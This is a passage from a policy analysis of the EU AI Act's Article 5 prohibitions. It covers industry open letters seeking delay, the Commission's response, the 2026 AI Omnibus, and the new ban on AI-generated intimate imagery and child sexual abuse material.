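Consumer advocates dispute the premise of these lists. Public Citizen's *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* called the report a "value judgment" about American priorities and criticized it for including policies that do not openly discriminate. Companies from every country must obey Article 5 when they sell in the EU, so an American firm would need more than the ban itself to show unfair treatment.

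### Common definitions instead of common bans

The associations favour international agreement over rules that one government imposes on others. CCIA Europe wanted governments to coordinate extensively before adopting export controls, and then to put the controls in general legislation that did not single out AI. The open letter of June 2023 called for a transatlantic framework. BSA's *EU* (2024) asked the Commission to keep its interpretation of "AI system" in line with the definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, so that the term would mean the same around the world.

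The industry was largely asking for a definition of AI that Parliament had already accepted in June 2023, when it aligned its text with the OECD's (GALA, 2023). A common definition helps a company tell whether its product counts as AI in several countries, but it does not settle which uses those countries should forbid. CCIA Europe did not name any practice that it wanted governments to prohibit together.

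CCIA Europe did not object to European influence as such. It ended its 2023 paper by advising the EU that it could best inspire other jurisdictions with rules that help companies develop useful AI.

### Has there been a Brussels effect?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through the market. In her account, companies follow a strict EU rule everywhere when they need their European customers and a separate version for Europe would cost too much to run. Other governments may then copy the rule, sometimes at the urging of companies that already comply.

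The Article 5 bans fit this theory only in part. The European market is large and the fines are high, but many companies can cheaply separate a banned use from the rest of their business. A supplier of meeting software can switch off emotion tracking for European employers and leave it on elsewhere. Microsoft chose a single set of terms anyway, which shows that a large company can operate under common prohibitions. But Microsoft is only one company and already had similar limits, so its choice is weak evidence for the industry as a whole.

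Governments have copied the Act unevenly. Vietnam enacted its law on 10 December 2025, with effect from 1 March 2026, and IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls it a "clear manifestation of the Brussels effect" because of its system of risk categories. By November 2025, however, the draft law's bans set a much looser standard than Article 5's list of practices. According to Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*, the draft prohibited systems that could seriously and irreparably harm human rights, national security or public order, as well as those made for illegal acts.

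Other jurisdictions have borrowed less, and have so far adopted the EU's risk categories more than its bans. Brazil's bill went to a special committee in the lower house, according to Chambers' *Artificial intelligence*. South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, sets duties for "high-impact" AI but has no comparable list of bans. Texas passed a law in 2025 that forbids government bodies to use AI for social scoring, which is closer to the Commission's 2021 draft than to the final Article 5.

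### The case for common prohibitions

Some of the industry's arguments support common bans. BSA wants consistent laws because conflicting ones are expensive for companies to follow. If every country prohibited the same short list of practices, that would make laws consistent at least as well as a common definition would. It would also address CCIA Europe's objection to unilateral action, and European exporters would no longer lose business to foreign rivals that faced no ban.

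The moral argument for an export ban is that if a system that ranks citizens by their behaviour wrongs people in Europe, it wrongs people elsewhere in the same way, and they may have weaker courts and data protection laws to defend them. This argument does not depend on trade. CCIA Europe's objections do not address it, because they concern who should impose a ban and by what procedure.

Vietnam's November draft illustrates the main risk of other countries copying the bans. A government can adopt the idea of unacceptable AI and apply it to threats to public order, a term some governments use for peaceful criticism. Companies that want predictable rules and campaigners who want to protect dissidents therefore both have reason to prefer a specific list of bans, with exceptions and judicial checks, to a general power to ban dangerous AI.

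## The open letters of 2023 and 2025 and the campaign for delay

European business leaders published two widely reported open letters about the AI Act. In June 2023 they objected to the rules for foundation models, as general-purpose AI models were then known, and in July 2025 they asked for a delay to duties that did not yet apply. Neither letter mentions the Article 5 bans. The EU granted part of the delay in the AI Omnibus of 2026, which also lengthened the list of bans.

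### The letter of June 2023

The first letter appeared on 30 June 2023, sixteen days after Parliament voted for its long list of bans. The published text carries just over 160 names, including Siemens chief executive Roland Busch, Renault chief executive Luca de Meo, Airbus chairman René Obermann and the three founders of Mistral AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed. Many of the others came from companies that buy AI rather than develop it, such as Heineken, Danone and Carrefour.

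The signatories mainly objected that Parliament's text would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". They expected the costs and liability risks to drive innovative companies abroad and investors out of European AI, leaving Europe less productive than the United States. They thought this especially dangerous because they considered generative AI as important as the internet and the silicon chip.

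The signatories supported some regulation. They wrote that the law must enforce a duty of care in developing models, standard labels for AI-generated content, and safety tests before a new model's release. But they objected to fixing detailed rules in legislation while so little was known about the real risks. They wanted the law to state broad principles, and an EU body of experts to apply and adapt them as the technology changed. They also asked for a legally binding framework with the United States.

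The letter does not mention social scoring, face scraping, emotion recognition or any other prohibited practice, and all its specific objections concern foundation models. Two passages could still suggest opposition to the bans. In one, the signatories ask lawmakers to revise the latest version of the Act, which included Parliament's longer list of prohibited practices. In the other, they call for a law confined to broad principles, which would have no room for a list of specific bans, but that passage is about generative AI.

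Press coverage still connected the signatories' criticism to the bans. Fortune reported that the Act would ban facial recognition and the scraping of biometric data, mentioned the transparency rules, and then said the signatories thought "these regulations" could curtail progress. A reader would reasonably conclude that the head of Siemens opposed the ban on face scraping.

Lawmakers rejected the letter's central request, and the final Act regulates general-purpose models regardless of how they are used. It still resembles the signatories' proposal in one respect, with the Commission's AI Office supervising these models and a voluntary code of practice supplying much of the detail.

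### The letter of July 2025

The EU AI Champions Initiative published the second letter, titled "Stop the Clock", on 3 July 2025. It asks the Commission to propose a two-year pause "before key obligations enter into force". The letter names the obligations for general-purpose models, due to apply in August 2025, and those for high-risk systems, due in August 2026.

The signatories argued that companies could not prepare properly because guidelines and technical standards were still unfinished. The code of practice for general-purpose models had not been published either, although the duties it was meant to explain would apply within weeks. The signatories also argued that two more years would give the EU time to simplify the rules.

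The letter does not mention Article 5, and a clock-stop could not have helped a company that objected to its bans, which had already applied for five months. The argument about missing guidance did not apply to the bans either, since the Commission had published its guidelines on them in February. The signatories complain of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations", which sounds like the trade associations' objection to the bans, but they ask for simpler rules on general-purpose models, high-risk systems and digital regulation in general. RCR Wireless observed in *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* that they never disputed the principles of the legislation.

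According to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025), the heads of more than 30 startups signed a separate letter that week calling the Act a "rushed ticking time bomb". They feared that unclear rules on general-purpose models would lead to a patchwork of national regulations, which American companies could better afford to deal with.

### The signatories in 2025

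News reports differ on the number of signatories. SiliconANGLE, citing the Financial Times, counted the chief executives of 44 companies, Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* gave 46, and Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*, gave 49. RCR Wireless printed a list of 50 organisations, including the initiative itself, the European AI Forum, the German AI Association and the German Startup Association. Leaving out these four, which are not ordinary companies, gives 46, and this may explain Techzine's figure.

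The 2025 letter had about 50 signatories at publication, and the initiative's website now lists 58. Eight of them are from organisations missing from the earlier list, such as the photo-editing company Photoroom and the European aerospace and defence industry association. Twenty of the 58 had also signed the 2023 letter, among them Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI and Alexandre Bompard of Carrefour.

Siemens did not sign the second letter, although China Daily named it as a signatory. The newspaper probably confused it with Siemens Energy, a separate company whose chief executive, Christian Bruch, signed both letters. Roland Busch of Siemens signed only the first. He later said he had refused to sign a call for postponement because it did not go far enough. According to osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*, he saw no point in pausing the Act only to introduce a stricter version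 later, and wanted lawmakers to change its substance in the meantime. Techzine connects his refusal with a letter from companies including Google and Meta, neither of which is on the initiative's list, so he may have been talking about a different appeal. Either way, he criticised the Act for contradicting itself and overlapping with other laws.

### The Commission's refusal and the opposing letter

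The Commission rejected the request the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that "there is no stop the clock", IAPP reported. He also ruled out a grace period and said the deadlines were set in law. But the Commission was under pressure from governments as well as companies. Poland had raised the idea of a pause at a meeting of ministers in June, and the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years.

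On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts asked the Commission not to delay the Act or reopen its text. Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the legal scholar Karen Yeung were among those who signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). Unlike the business leaders, the signatories mentioned the bans, praising the Act for "prohibiting some types of AI" because of the risks to fundamental and consumer rights. They opposed even targeted amendments because they feared that lawmakers would weaken other protections once they reopened the text. They cited an earlier simplification package, which had cut back EU rules on companies' environmental and social responsibilities.

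They also disputed the industry's main argument, that companies needed more time because the standards were late. They said industry was itself mainly responsible for the late standards, and cited research by Corporate Europe Observatory on companies' influence over them. Influence alone does not prove that companies slowed the work, and the lateness was a real problem for manufacturers that had no part in writing the standards.

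Some supporters of the Act took a middle position. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said at an IAPP event that a delay was acceptable, but that a long one could deprive the law of momentum. He later became one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Omnibus.

### Meta's request to pause the whole Act

Meta (2025) asked for much more than the open letter had. In a submission dated 14 October to the Commission's call for evidence on simplifying digital law, it called on the Commission to pause "the implementation and enforcement of the EU AI Act" so that lawmakers could reform it. The submission is available in the German parliament's lobby register.

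Taken literally, Meta's proposed pause in enforcing the Act included Article 5, since Meta made no exception for it. The article's bans and fines already applied, so a pause would have stopped authorities from penalising social scoring or face scraping.

None of the reforms that Meta lists in its summary would change a ban. It wanted the EU to remove the rules for general-purpose models, ease those for high-risk systems, avoid applying copyright rules outside the EU, and reduce the number of national authorities. Meta also argued that the Act should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, as Article 5 already does. The submission is therefore good evidence that Meta would have accepted a suspension of the bans, but weak evidence that it wanted them repealed.

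Meta supported its request by noting that many European chief executives had signed initiatives for a moratorium on enforcing the Act. The July letter had asked for a narrower delay, covering only duties that had not yet started.

### From refusal to the AI Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned. On 19 November, less than five months after its refusal, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which would delay the duties for high-risk systems. Under the proposal, once the Commission had decided that standards and other support were ready, companies would have had six months to comply for listed uses such as hiring and twelve months for AI built into regulated products. Without such a decision, the duties would have applied from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for the products.

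Parliament preferred fixed dates. On 26 March 2026 it adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and added a ban on AI "nudifier" systems, which turn ordinary pictures of people into nude ones. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline for high-risk systems.

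The final law fixed the two dates that the Commission had proposed as the latest possible. It delayed the rules for listed uses by sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027, instead of the two years that the business leaders had requested. It delayed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose AI, which had been the more urgent half of the request.

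Lawmakers accepted much of the industry's reasoning about high-risk systems. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that late standards and the slow creation of national supervisory and testing arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Governments were responsible for those arrangements. Arba Kokalari, who led the negotiations with McNamara, told Parliament that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Her statement was too sweeping, because the bans and the general-purpose duties continued to apply and most of the remaining provisions started in August 2026.

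### What the trade associations asked for

CCIA Europe's *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026), published in January, makes eight recommendations, none of them about Article 5. The association called the Commission's flexible timetable complex and arbitrary, and asked for the two dates that the final law later set. It wanted the Commission to move the new deadlines into a separate proposal if the negotiations dragged on.

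It was less successful with some of its other requests, as the table shows.

| CCIA Europe's request, January 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates for high-risk duties | Granted |
| Twelve extra months to mark AI-generated content, for new and existing systems | Until 2 December 2026, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| Keep the wider permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias | Kept, where strictly necessary |
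| Keep the proposal to free companies from a binding duty to train staff in AI | Companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy |
| Give all companies the exemptions meant for smaller firms | Extended to "small mid-caps", firms just above the limit for small and medium-sized ones |

One proposal in the paper could have affected the bans indirectly. CCIA Europe wanted the Act to use the definition of biometric data in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That definition covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, a condition the Act's definition lacks. Under the GDPR definition, an employer might have argued that the ban on workplace emotion recognition does not cover software that detects irritation in a voice but cannot identify the speaker, because such software does not use biometric data. CCIA Europe presented the change as a way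 to remove inconsistencies between laws and did not mention this effect. Neither Parliament nor the Council included the proposal in their announcements of the main changes.

BSA said in May that the deal disappointed it, even though companies had gained more time for high-risk systems.

### The ban added in 2026

Civil society groups had warned against reopening the Act for fear of losing protections, but the AI Omnibus kept the eight original bans in Article 5 and added to them. The Commission had not proposed any new bans. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the addition to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and sexual images of people who had not consented.

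The addition has two parts, which Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) counts as two new prohibitions. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless the person has given consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The second covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception where national law recognises a defence, such as for legitimate police work. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

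A company that provides an AI system breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such material, as with an app that advertises its ability to undress people in photographs. A company that provides a general image generator also breaks it if the forbidden output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Jarovsky (2026) quotes these conditions in full in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. An organisation that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make the material, so an advertising agency that accidentally produces a nude picture of a real actress has not broken it.

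The preamble narrows the prohibition further. Developers may still give their systems the technical ability to generate images, and cartoons or physically impossible bodies do not count as realistic. An online shop may let customers try on clothes virtually if the pictures do not expose intimate parts or the customer has explicitly consented. Under the article itself, editing an existing nude photograph does not count as manipulation if the edit neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown.

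### How clear the new ban is

The trade associations had complained for years that the older bans were unclear. Lawmakers introduced the new ban partly to give providers and deployers clarity, and in some ways it does. Unlike the ban on manipulation, it does not depend on "significant harm". The preamble names the body parts concerned and gives examples of safeguards, including removing harmful material from training data, teaching a model to refuse requests, filtering its output and detecting abuse. This gives developers more practical advice than the original text on manipulation.

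Developers of general image generators still face uncertainty. The word "reproducible" suggests that a single freak result is not enough, but the law sets no threshold for how often a model must produce forbidden images before the ban applies. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. That standard will rise as technology improves, so a filter that is adequate in 2026 may not be two years later. The problem is greatest for companies that release their models for anyone to download, because they cannot fix copies that others already hold. Under the preamble, authorities should consider the method of release when they judge whether corrective measures are reasonable.

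People outside the industry were also concerned about responsibility for altered models. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written in April during the negotiations, argued that a third party who strips out a model's safety measures should be liable instead of the original provider. The campaign group also asked for a precise definition of consent. The final text largely meets both requests. A provider does not have to guard against output that requires significant technical modification, and a deployer who circumvents the safeguards to make forbidden material breaks the ban. The first rule benefits developers as much as AlgorithmWatch's approach would have suggested, because they do not have to answer for every altered copy of their models.

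National authorities and the AI Office enforce the new ban. On the day it took effect, the European Commission also used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the same day, and companies and campaigners can comment on them until 8 January 2027.
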